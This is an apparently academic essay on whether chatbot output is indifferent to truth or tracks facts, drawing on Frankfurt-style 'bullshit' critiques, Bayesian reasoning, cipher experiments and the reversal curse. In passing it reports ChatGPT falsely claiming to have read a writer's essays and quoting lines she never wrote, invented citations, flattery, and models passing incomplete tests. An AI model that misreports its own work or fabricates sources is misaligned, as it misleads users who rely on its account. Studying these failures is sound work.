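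The claim about function is more interesting because we can check it against what developers do. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On this account, the function of a language model's weights after pretraining is to give high probability to the next token in real text, because that explains why the model has those weights. This is different from convincing people or being accurate, since pretraining rewards a dull, clumsy or false continuation whenever the original text was dull, clumsy or false.

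Developers do try to make chatbots accurate during post-training. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the three Glasgow philosophers describe human trainers as judging whether the output is sensible speech. Pantsar and Fabry's preprint *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024) gives a fuller list of what developers want from this stage: grammatical, coherent text and answers that are factually correct and not harmful.

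Hicks and colleagues can reasonably reply that wanting accuracy is different from selecting for it. If raters reward whatever sounds right, then on Wright's account the function of the resulting weights is to win approval, which is uncomfortably close to a bullshitter's function. The reply doesn't work where a program checks the answers. If weights survive because they led to correct proofs and working code, then getting those things right is at least part of their function. A model can learn to pass incomplete tests without solving the problem, but so can a student. The same model could therefore have the function of being right when it answers questions about algebra, but only of pleasing people when it answers questions about medieval history. The argument from function supports the bullshit verdict for some subjects, but it is hard to see how it could do so for all of them.

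*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge 2025) draws on Wright and on a rival account by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it. The rival account gives less support to the critics. Companies offer chatbots as a replacement for search engines, and people use them to look things up, so informing people would be one of a chatbot's functions. An invented court case would then be a malfunction, whereas Hicks and colleagues hold that a chatbot is working exactly as intended when it invents one. Who is right depends on whether the selection process or the intended use determines a machine's function, and we can't settle that by observing the machine's behaviour.

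### Is "hallucination" a bad word?

The Glasgow philosophers want "bullshit" to replace "hallucination". In Scientific American, they contrast chatbots with Macbeth, who sees a dagger in the air because his eyesight, which normally keeps him in touch with his surroundings, has failed him. In 2023, a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT for a legal brief discovered that it had cited a case that didn't exist. Nothing comparable to Macbeth's eyesight fails when a chatbot does this, because the program works in the same way when it is right. They reject "confabulation" for the same reason, since it suggests that the model fills a gap in its memory only when the answer is false.

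They infer from this that the errors show the system to be bullshitting "even when it's right", but that doesn't follow. A weather forecaster runs the same equations on the days she is right as on the days she is wrong, and that doesn't make her correct forecasts bullshit. A procedure that produces both truths and falsehoods may be very sensitive to the facts or not sensitive at all. We trust the forecaster because meteorologists kept the equations that predicted the weather, so the question is again what the procedure was selected to do. The common procedure is a fair reason to dislike the term "hallucination", but it doesn't support replacing it with "bullshit".

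Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three words. They judge a metaphor by whether knowing about one thing, such as people who hallucinate, helps us understand another, and they think comparisons with the human mind don't help here. They prefer to speak of "issues" in the software, and they expect mistakes wherever content doesn't fit the general patterns the model has learned. Their wording is sober, but readers can learn almost nothing from the word "issue" about when to expect a mistake.

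The case for the word "bullshit" is partly practical. The Glasgow philosophers worry that talk of hallucination leads people to think the program has a mind and lets companies blame the program for its mistakes. They may be right, but the practical benefits of saying "bullshit" don't show that the word is accurate.

### What evidence would count?

Hicks and colleagues concede that a system designed only to produce likely or convincing text will be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text. A good human bullshitter is also right quite often, because some truth makes the rest more believable. A high score on a test of general knowledge therefore doesn't refute their position.

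Suppose a quiz has 1,000 questions, and on 900 of them the answer that sounds best is also true. A bullshitter, who always gives the best-sounding answer, scores 90 percent. An honest contestant, who answers only when she has good reason to, might score only 80. Only the other 100 questions can expose the bullshitter, because he gets all of them wrong.

We can put this more generally. Let *U* be the event that a system makes a certain statement, *T* the statement's being true, and *C* how convincing it sounds. A system whose output is indifferent to truth satisfies

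$$P(U\mid T,C)=P(U\mid \text{not }T,C)$$

so once we fix how convincing a statement sounds, its truth makes no further difference to whether the system produces it. Such a system can still be accurate, as long as *T* and *C* usually go together.

One difficulty is that *C* depends on the audience. A panel of historians will find a date convincing only if it is correct, so a bullshitter has to get his dates right in front of them. The cases where the audience can't check are the revealing ones. If a user would have accepted any French surname, a model that writes "I don't know who the mayor was" is not behaving like someone who only wants to convince.

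Another difficulty is that an honest person can satisfy the equation. If she has read the same misleading books as everyone else, she will believe the best-sounding answer to all 100 difficult questions and get them wrong in good faith. Before calling a contestant a bullshitter, we would want to know that he had the right answer in memory and never consulted it. If he consulted it to steer the audience away from it, he would be closer to a liar. For a language model, this means looking inside the network as well as at its answers, and some researchers have tried to measure indifference to truth by comparing the two.

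The training record is a third source of evidence, because it shows whether rewards depended on being correct or only on seeming so.

Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT can't care about truth because it can't care about anything, and that this follows as a matter of conceptual necessity. No experiment could count against that claim. But it would be equally true of a machine that had never made a mistake, so we can't use it to decide whether to rely on what a chatbot says. Their claim that chatbots aim to be convincing rather than accurate is better, because evidence could show that it is wrong.

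### Can a thing without attitudes be indifferent?

One objection is that indifference is itself an attitude. A person who is indifferent to football has some idea of what it is and isn't interested, whereas a teapot has no attitude toward it. Fisher raises this objection but grants, for the sake of argument, that lacking an attitude is enough to count as indifference.

She could have pressed it, but it wouldn't have been decisive. People also say that the rain is indifferent to their wedding plans, correctly meaning that the plans make no difference to the rain. A thing needs no mind to be indifferent in this sense, but lacking a mind doesn't make it indifferent either. A bathroom scale has no attitude towards anybody's weight, yet its reading depends on that weight. We would have to find out whether a language model is indifferent to truth in this sense.

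Fisher raises a different objection. Bullshitting is a way of saying things, and on the usual view a speaker says something only if she has the right intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither says anything. If a language model has no intentions, it would seem not to say anything either, so there would be no claim whose truth it could be indifferent to.

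Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless, but tries to explain why conversations with them are still worth having. Most theories of meaning require a speaker to have communicative intentions, to follow conventions that she could have broken, or to stand in the right causal or social relations to the things she talks about. Mallory thinks that current chatbots meet none of these requirements. On his account, users treat the output as meaningful in a game of make-believe, much as children treat a doll as a baby.

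Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that played a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who had watched him work on it for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Mallory thinks she was imagining a therapist while knowing there wasn't one, whereas Weizenbaum thought people who reacted as she did were deluded.

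Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. Someone who learns that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has learned where a town is, although Italy is not a boot. In the same way, a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned a fact.

If Mallory is right, chatbots don't literally bullshit, because they don't literally say anything. The critic can still object that their text is produced without regard for truth, just as a map can't lie but may be drawn partly from imagination. People who rely on the text would still need to know which parts are accurate. Mallory also distinguishes what a chatbot's words mean from what its network represents. A parrot's brain can represent its surroundings even if its squawks mean nothing, so the make-believe view is compatible with a model that carries a lot of information about the world.

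### Fisher's test and the pond

Fisher's own solution is to define a kind of bullshitting that a mindless machine can do. In her sense, a model is "mindlessly bullshitting" when it responds to a request for facts with content that could be true or false, without first assessing whether it is true. The restriction to requests for facts is sensible, because someone who asks for a fictional story doesn't expect it to be true. Fisher thinks ordinary next-word generation counts as bullshitting unless the system has some procedure for verifying its answers, so language models don't have to bullshit.

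She illustrates this with two answers. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT placed it in the summer of 1992, at a local event or garden party, and said that Major came out soaked and smiling and that the episode endeared him to the public. When she gave it the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of such a fall and that she might be misremembering.

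It looked to Fisher as if ChatGPT had started to check its answers. She adds in a note that it probably hadn't, since other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts. Two conversations can't show much. Random sampling could have led the same model to give both answers on the same day, or OpenAI might have trained it in the meantime to be suspicious of odd premises. The October answer is still a good example of bullshit, because every detail is what one would expect of a politician falling into a pond, and a bullshitter would choose details for their plausibility.

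Fisher describes several ways to add a check. A system could write a draft, compare it with online sources and remove whatever they contradict. It could recognize a request for facts and pass it to other software, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI connected it to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers to factual and mathematical questions. Or it could retrieve documents and present what they contain. Even a system that checks its answers against bad sources would not be bullshitting, just as a person with poor evidence may be sincere. Fisher also allows that a system that checked its answers and released only the false ones would be doing something more like lying.

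Hicks and colleagues are unimpressed by such additions. They say a chatbot uses a database only to make its text more convincing, and writes its queries the same way it writes everything else. They cite tests from 2023 in which connecting a chatbot to Wolfram|Alpha brought only moderate improvement. Those results are old now that chatbots routinely search the web, but the objection in principle doesn't depend on them. That objection is not very strong either, because if the database held a different figure for the distance between two cities, a working system would give the user that figure. The answer therefore depends on the record, whatever purpose one thinks the system uses it for.

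The more serious problem for Fisher's definition is the word "assessed". Most honest people who say that Paris is the capital of France don't check first. They remember it, and we don't accuse them of bullshitting, because they formed the memory by a process that responded to the facts. If people don't need a separate check, it is unclear why machines should. A network might also contain something that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and affects which tokens come out, without a separate step that a programmer could identify. Fisher writes that, as far as we know, language models don't assess the truth of their output. That is an empirical claim about what happens inside the network, and under her definition, whether the models are bullshitting depends on it.

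### Motives, actors and compasses

Routledge judges that Fisher, Tigard, and a third reply by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) either fail to engage Hicks and colleagues on their own terms or address only part of their argument. That seems fair to Fisher, who wins part of the dispute by changing the definition. Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025) is a short guide to when calling bullshit on ChatGPT is a good idea and when it might not be. Anyone who accepts that the answer varies has given up the claim that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit. Hicks and colleagues would answer that they are describing the process, which is the same whether the user wants a date or a limerick. But then their label can't help users decide which answers to distrust.

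In the magazine article *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, which summarizes his case, Routledge (2025) says that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and that the concept collapses without one. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing along to a song are both indifferent to the truth of their words, but neither is bullshitting. Easwaran (2023) has a related worry about Frankfurt's account as a whole. A definition based only on disregard for truth would include much of the speech that aims at something else, such as making a promise or naming a ship.

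These examples count against soft bullshit as Hicks and colleagues define it, but the definition is easy to repair. It could require indifference to truth in a setting where the audience expects truth. A theatre audience knows that the actor isn't informing them about Denmark, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine takes the answer as information. The added condition would exclude the actor and the singer without requiring a motive, and the chatbot's output would still count as soft bullshit. If Routledge insists on a motive, Gorrieri offers one in the company's wish to keep its users.

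Routledge also calls the critique incoherent in its broader aims, and those aims do conflict. Hicks and colleagues object to "hallucination" because it makes software sound human, but "bullshitter" is a word for people, and their argument for hard bullshit gives the software something like a wish to deceive. They can avoid this by claiming only soft bullshit and calling the software a "bullshit machine". However, Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying because the bullshitter ignores the truth, while the liar acknowledges it by opposing it. If nobody is ignoring the truth, it is less clear how much of that moral criticism still applies.

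Routledge, a lecturer, also has practical reasons to dislike the label. In one 2025 survey, 88 percent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, and he thinks students can't learn from a blanket insult which answers to question. He suggests silly but separate names for two different failures, "botsplaining" for confident explanations without any basis and "botlicking" for flattery.

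Routledge's best point is a comparison between a language model and a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet travellers use it to find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge concludes that a model can track truth indirectly and that calling it indifferent to truth is misleading.

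Hicks and colleagues accept nearly all of this. They write that where ChatGPT tracks truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". The disagreement is over "incidentally". People make compasses to point north and would stop making them if the Earth's magnetic field no longer lined up with north, so a compass doesn't point north incidentally. How far the same is true of a language model depends on what its developers selected it for, which varies with the subject and the stage of training.

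A compass is also wrong in a systematic way. It points to magnetic north, which differs from geographic north by an angle that depends on location, so a navigator with the right chart can correct for it. A bullshitter's mistakes depend on what his audience would like to hear, so a chart of the world wouldn't help anyone correct them.

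## The fact-tracking position: the argument from systematic behaviour

A navigator can correct a compass because its errors depend on where the ship is. Philosophers who think that language models track facts make a similar claim about the models. In their view the answers, right and wrong, form a pattern that depends on how things are in the world. The argument has four steps:

1. A language model's answers, including its wrong ones, form a pattern.
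2. The pattern matches the structure of the facts.
3. The best explanation of the match is that the model encodes those facts and uses them to produce its answers.
4. So the model has information about the world.

If the argument works, a model carries information about the world, and that information governs at least some of what it writes. This conclusion falls somewhere between the two sides of the public debate that Millière and Buckner describe, in which some people credit language models with human-like capacities and others see shallow pattern matching. Whether the model also aims at truth is a separate question.

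The first premise can be true even if most of a model's answers are wrong. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) imagine a series of answers to the question "What is the capital of Missouri?" that runs from Jefferson City, which is correct, through St. Louis, Omaha, Los Angeles, Moscow and the Andromeda galaxy to "Only on Tuesdays". Someone who says St. Louis has made a small mistake, but someone who says "Only on Tuesdays" has probably not understood the question. The strongest version of the premise is that a model's errors cluster near the start of such a series, so that a person who knows the facts could predict many of the errors.

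According to the second premise, the pattern has to come from the facts. An n-gram model's output also has a pattern, but it comes only from common phrases. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) support this premise by looking at the training text. People have spent centuries writing down what they observed and worked out, so the text is "tightly tethered to the world". Gomes and Shyam therefore reject the choice between tracking words and tracking the things the words refer to. The text's connection to the world is enough for weak tracking, which a printed atlas also has. A stronger version of the premise is that a model's answers still match the facts when the wording is new or when no text states the answer.

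The third premise is the hardest to defend, because the best explanation must be better than its rivals, and the text-statistics explanation is a serious rival. Cappelen and Dever accept an even stronger claim, that ordinary conversations with ChatGPT already show that it knows things. Levinstein and Herrmann more cautiously call it "a very live hypothesis" that language models track truths about the world.

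### Predicting text can require facts

The third premise would fail if a system trained to predict text could not track truth at all. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan came close to claiming this in 2022. He wrote that a basic language model only calculates which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of those words. Levinstein and Herrmann think that he and the parrot critics make the same mistake: they treat a system's goal as a complete account of how it achieves that goal.

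Their investor, who needs accurate beliefs to make a profit, illustrates a general point in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In the standard theory, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where *P*(*s*) is how probable the agent thinks it is that the world is in state *s*, and *U*(*a*,*s*) is how good the result of *a* would be in that state. Utility is all the agent cares about. But the agent can't work out which action is best without the probabilities, and if they are badly wrong it will usually choose badly.

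Evolution is another case. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, not true belief, but W. V. Quine observed that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before they reproduce. Many philosophers conclude that selection has often favoured accurate beliefs because they help creatures survive.

Suppose, for example, that a training document reads "The train left Lyon at 9.17 and arrived two hours and five minutes later, at 11." and the next token gives the minutes. A network that has learned only that some number of minutes comes next might spread its probability evenly over all 60, for a penalty of about 4.1. A network that adds the journey time to the departure time and gives "22" a probability of 0.95 has a penalty of about 0.05. Training will favour the second network, although the training procedure contains no explicit rule about truth or train times.

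Evolution and training don't always favour accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann cite a model by Rory Smead in which creatures gain an evolutionary advantage by misperceiving the payoffs of their interactions with each other. Other models describe environments where learning about its surroundings before acting doesn't help an organism, or even harms it. A language model is trained to predict what people write, and people make mistakes. If most people on a forum think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training on the forum rewards "Sydney". A network trained on both the forum and an atlas might do best by encoding both the real capital and how careful each kind of writer is. It would then still write "Sydney" when the prompt looked like a forum post, despite having the right information.

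The argument doesn't show that any actual network encodes facts, since a network can also lower its penalty by storing common phrases. Levinstein and Herrmann also admit that they haven't fully answered the worry about world models. They suggest looking for a network's latent variables, which are quantities it never observes directly but uses to make predictions. For example, someone predicting coin tosses sees only heads and tails but might base her predictions on an estimate of the coin's bias. If a network's latent variables correspond to things such as the positions of cities, it would be reasonable to say that the network has a world model.

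Gomes and Shyam respond to a different worry, that text gives a model only second-hand contact with the world. They borrow Alexander Bird's idea that knowledge is "Markovian", meaning that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge, whatever observations it originally came from. Someone who learns the heights of Everest and Mont Blanc from a book can work out the difference without having surveyed either mountain. Gomes and Shyam add that none of this shows what current systems can do.

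### Going whole hog

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further, arguing that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans, though they set aside whether it is conscious. They start from the simple observations that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France, makes suggestions when asked for help with a weekend in Paris, and revises its answer when corrected about who wrote a book.

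Cappelen and Dever then argue from connections between mental features. On their account, anything that reliably answers a range of questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things also believes them. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. Each connection makes the next feature likely, so a person who grants that ChatGPT answers questions is soon committed to the "whole hog", meaning the full set of these features.

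Cappelen and Dever stress that this is an argument from evidence. They claim that behaviour is a good sign of having a mind, not that having a mind consists in behaving in a certain way. Biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, you can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by getting some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, without first having a theory of language. Cappelen and Dever think that people detect minds with well over 99 percent reliability, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker. They also note that people stand by what they say about chatbots. A man who complains that his refrigerator is angry will take it back when challenged, but a woman who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will not.

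The argument from systematic behaviour lets its proponents dismiss thought experiments such as the octopus. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't weaken the evidence. Likewise, the possibility of a mindless system that talks as we do doesn't show that ChatGPT is one.

The main objection is that ChatGPT's training makes it much more than a bare possibility that the model behaves this way without understanding anything. Standing over a corpse with a knife is good evidence of guilt because innocent people rarely do it, but it would be poor evidence in a theatre during a murder mystery. Language models learn from text written by people with minds, and human raters then reward the answers they like. This would make a model's output resemble the speech of someone who understands, whether or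 not the model does.

A conversation described in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) shows how far the ordinary signs of having read a text can mislead. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "stunning" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written.

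Cappelen and Dever can say that such illusions don't last, and Guinzburg did find out. They make this point about ELIZA, the therapist program. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to a program wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences and asked to talk in person. But ELIZA's crude replies exposed it, and training on human text removes that kind of clumsiness. Cappelen and Dever accept that a detector of minds may really respond to something that merely accompanies them, in which case it would fail when one occurs without the other. They doubt that people rely on a human-looking body, because readers attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. People more likely rely on fluent, relevant conversation, which until recently almost never occurred without a mind.

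Stone and Stojnić also give a reason to stop at the first connection in the network. They think a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary English meaning and is true, even if the chatbot has no mental states, intentions or rationality. Cappelen and Dever reply to a similar position that if Claude's answer doesn't come from knowledge, it looks like "an unexplained fluke". The reply fails for this example because thousands of documents state the capital of Spain, and word statistics would explain the answer quite well.

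Other critics point to failures. When asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 answered that a Dave Yeates had walked the seabed at low tide in about five hours in 1975. Cappelen and Dever's response to failures in general is that people, especially eight-year-olds, also contradict themselves and make things up. They suggest that ChatGPT may have a strong compulsion to answer, even with nonsense when a question has no correct answer. This explanation is plausible but easy to give after the fact. The chatbot's next answer is more informative. When asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered no and explained that the water was too wide and too deep. It apparently had the relevant information all along, but that information didn't determine its first answer.

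Cappelen and Dever also reply to the bullshit critics. They argue that ChatGPT acquired the aim of truth from its training history, because millions of people tried to write something true, their efforts produced a mostly true body of text, and training kept the weights that predicted it well. But pretraining rewards predicting false text as much as predicting true text, and by the same reasoning weights selected on novels or advertisements would acquire the aims of novelists or advertisers. The history might give a model something like an aim at truth on subjects where the writers had that aim, but this is a much weaker conclusion.

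### Four kinds of pattern

The argument from systematic behaviour doesn't assume that language models have minds, so it can survive the objection to Cappelen and Dever. It relies on patterns in the models' behaviour that word statistics would not produce, and its defenders cite four main kinds.

One kind of systematic behaviour is agreement across wordings and languages. A model may answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, when asked where the Australian parliament sits, and when asked either question in Thai. The text-statistics explanation predicts most of this too, because Thai documents also give the capital of Australia, and English documents word it in many ways. Agreement on an unusual mistake would be stronger evidence. If a model gave the same wrong year for an obscure battle in Thai, Finnish and English, it would probably be using a single internal record, though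 an inaccurate one, rather than separate word habits, unless the mistake had spread through translations of a single article.

There is also evidence that models give conflicting answers when a prompt is reworded. Cappelen and Dever gave ChatGPT the old puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, but with a boat large enough for everything. It gave the usual solution with several crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that the puzzle was familiar, it put everything in the boat at once. They compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too fast. The text-statistics explanation accounts for the first answer at least as well, since the boat is small in nearly every document about this puzzle.

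Near misses are another kind of pattern. A model that encoded US geography imperfectly might well say that St. Louis is the capital of Missouri, but word statistics would favour the same mistake, just as they favour Sydney for Australia. Numerical estimates can separate the two explanations better. Suppose a model puts two villages 41 kilometres apart when the true distance is 38, and no document gives the distance. Word statistics could supply a plausible distance, but there is no obvious reason why it should be close to the right one, or why the model should do equally well for hundreds of other pairs.

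A model may also draw correct inferences from stored facts. For example, it can answer "the Seine" when asked which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. It could do this by combining two facts, or by relying on a direct association, since "Eiffel Tower" and "Seine" often appear in the same paragraph. A better test is a question whose answer hardly any text states, such as whether Paris is north of the capital of Mongolia.

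Failures of inference are also relevant evidence. Berglund and colleagues found a "reversal curse" in language models. In figures that Cappelen and Dever repeat, GPT-4 was right 79 percent of the time on questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33 percent of the time on questions such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might do the same, because they keep a mental file on Tom Cruise but not on his mother. A telephone directory is a closer comparison, because it contains all the information needed to find a person from a number but is arranged so that only finding a number from a name is easy. The model may therefore store the information it fails to give, but the failure is evidence against the idea that it can use its facts freely. The text-statistics explanation predicted the failure more directly, since people write about Tom Cruise's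 mother mostly in documents about Tom Cruise.

The last kind of systematic behaviour is confidence that varies with accuracy. If answers that a model gives a probability of 0.9 are right about 90 percent of the time, and those it gives 0.5 are right about half the time, the model seems to have some information about which answers to trust. But a fact that appears in thousands of documents will tend to get both a high probability and a correct answer, so word statistics alone should produce much of this match. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations using questions whose more common answer is false, because word statistics alone would make the model confident and wrong. They can also compare questions about equally common subjects and check whether confidence still follows accuracy.

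### How much a pattern should count

Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. Let *F* be the fact-encoding explanation, *S* the text-statistics explanation and *E* the pattern that someone has observed. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the observation. The second is how many times more probable the pattern is under one explanation than under the other. All the figures below are invented.

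Suppose a model correctly names the capitals of well-known countries, and that this had a probability of 0.8 under fact-encoding and 0.6 under text statistics. The result multiplies the odds of fact-encoding by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. Someone who started at even odds and considers only these two explanations should now give fact-encoding a probability of about 57 percent. Suppose instead that the model gives accurate distances between villages that no document compares, and that this had a probability of 0.8 under fact-encoding but only 0.05 under text statistics. The factor is 16, so the same person should go from 50 to about 94 percent. A sceptic who started at 10 percent would reach about 13 percent from the capitals alone and 64 percent from the villages alone.

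The fact-encoding explanation predicts both results equally well, so they differ in strength as evidence only because the text-statistics explanation predicts one better than the other. A pattern can therefore be strong evidence for fact-encoding only if the text-statistics explanation does not predict it.

Many weak patterns can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Ten independent observations, each with a factor of 1.3, would multiply the odds by about 14. But ten correct capitals are not independent. If atlases and encyclopaedias in the training text explain why the model got the first few right, they make the rest almost certain under either explanation, so the later factors are close to 1. For the same reason, the enormous number of successful conversations with chatbots adds little to Cappelen and Dever's case.

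A test that can strongly support fact-encoding can also count strongly against it. If the model gets the villages wrong, the odds of fact-encoding fall to about a fifth of what they were (0.2/0.95). If it gets the capitals wrong, they fall only by half.

A figure as low as 0.05 is hard to justify in practice, because the text-statistics explanation is easy to stretch after the fact to fit the results. One way to check the figure is to give the same questions to a simple program that uses only counts of which words occur together in the training text. If the program also gets the distances about right, 0.05 was much too low.

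## Whether errors follow the facts or the statistics of text

In January 2023 David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time. ChatGPT answered with a paper that does not exist, "A Theory of Economic History" by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, supposedly published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 1969 and cited over 30,000 times.

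Smerdon then worked out how ChatGPT could have produced the answer from likely words, in a series of posts reproduced in *how chatster conjured up fake citation* (2023). Famous economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, and "History" is a likely word after "A Theory of Economic". North, an economic historian, has over 120,000 citations on Google Scholar, and he wrote his most cited co-authored book with Robert Thomas. He also edited the *Journal of Economic History* for some years and often published in it. Smerdon couldn't explain the date, 1969.

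A possible explanation for the year strengthens his account. The economist John Hicks published a real book called *A Theory of Economic History* in 1969, and the title and date may have come from citations of that book, with the wrong names attached.

So word co-occurrence alone can produce an error that is systematic in every detail. A column in the NZ Herald (2023) went further and concluded from the example that ChatGPT has no model of the world, only a model of what people tend to write. One answer is too little evidence for that. North did write with Thomas and edit the journal, and a network that encoded those facts, but had no list of the most cited papers, might have produced the same answer. The answer is about equally likely under both explanations, so by the Bayesian comparison it should hardly change anyone's mind.

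Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval found similar errors when they tested ChatGPT on economics questions. Over 30 percent of the citations from GPT-3.5 didn't exist. *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, a blog post on their study, puts the figure at over 20 percent for GPT-4 several months later.

### When the right answer is improbable text

Smerdon explained an error after seeing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted errors in advance. They reasoned as biologists do about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has a better memory for places than related jays that depend less on buried food. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, so the model should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has a fixed rule that makes probability irrelevant. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for predicting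 each token from the ones before it.)

One of their eleven tasks was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages when the answer was a likely English sentence and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97 percent accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was an unlikely one.

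Performance was also worse on rare tasks than on common ones. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy, but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32 percent. To check whether sorting backwards is simply harder, McCoy and colleagues also tested numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82 percent in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", while the two phrases for ordering numbers are about equally common. Frequency therefore explains the gap in word sorting much better than difficulty does.

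McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of probable answers with Bayes' rule. If *x* is the coded message and *y* is a possible decoding, then

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

where *P*(*x* | *y*) depends on the cipher and *P*(*y*) is how probable the decoding is as English. A program that applies the cipher exactly gives *P*(*x* | *y*) a value of zero for every decoding except the right one, so *P*(*y*) makes no difference. A network with a shaky grasp of the cipher leaves many decodings open, and *P*(*y*) then does much of the work. In rot-10, a much rarer cipher, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a doctor who founded a university into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Its rot-10 answers were on average 68.4 single-letter changes away from the correct ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13.

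These results count against the view that GPT-4 simply applied the rule, but they don't favour a pure text-statistics explanation either. An n-gram model would almost never decode a new and unlikely message, whereas GPT-4 decoded 13 percent of them. GPT-4 had apparently learned part of the rule for rot-13 and used the probabilities of English to fill in the rest, much as a person does when reading bad handwriting.

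Models that write a reasoning trace do much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 3 percent, while o1-preview scored 100 and 99.9 percent. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens to reach improbable answers. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, which makes sorting harder, it again sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

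*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found the same pattern in other models, including GPT-4o, which handled English words better than nonsense words in shift ciphers. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full set of tests on the leading models of 2026. Many of those models can write and run a short program that would decode any shift exactly, so a repeat would need to switch that ability off.

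### Facts learned in one direction

A model could be bad at applying rules such as ciphers and still hold plenty of facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested facts directly in *The Reversal Curse*. They gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts about fictitious people, so they knew exactly what the model had read about each one. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always in the same order. Some facts had the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others had the name first.

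After training on facts with the description first, GPT-3 supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when a new question gave the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when the question gave the name. After training with the name first, it was right 50 percent of the time when questions followed the trained order and never when they reversed it. In the reversed case, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and more wordings made no difference.

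A network that stored Hawthorne and his composition as a single fact should have done better than this. The text-statistics explanation fits well, because training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of…" rewards the network for predicting the description after the name, but never the name after the description. Berglund and colleagues point out that models such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so an inability to follow the logic doesn't explain the failure.

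"The Reversal Curse" reports that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. This gap is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had been trained on. They also suspected that OpenAI had trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals, though models without such training showed a similar gap.

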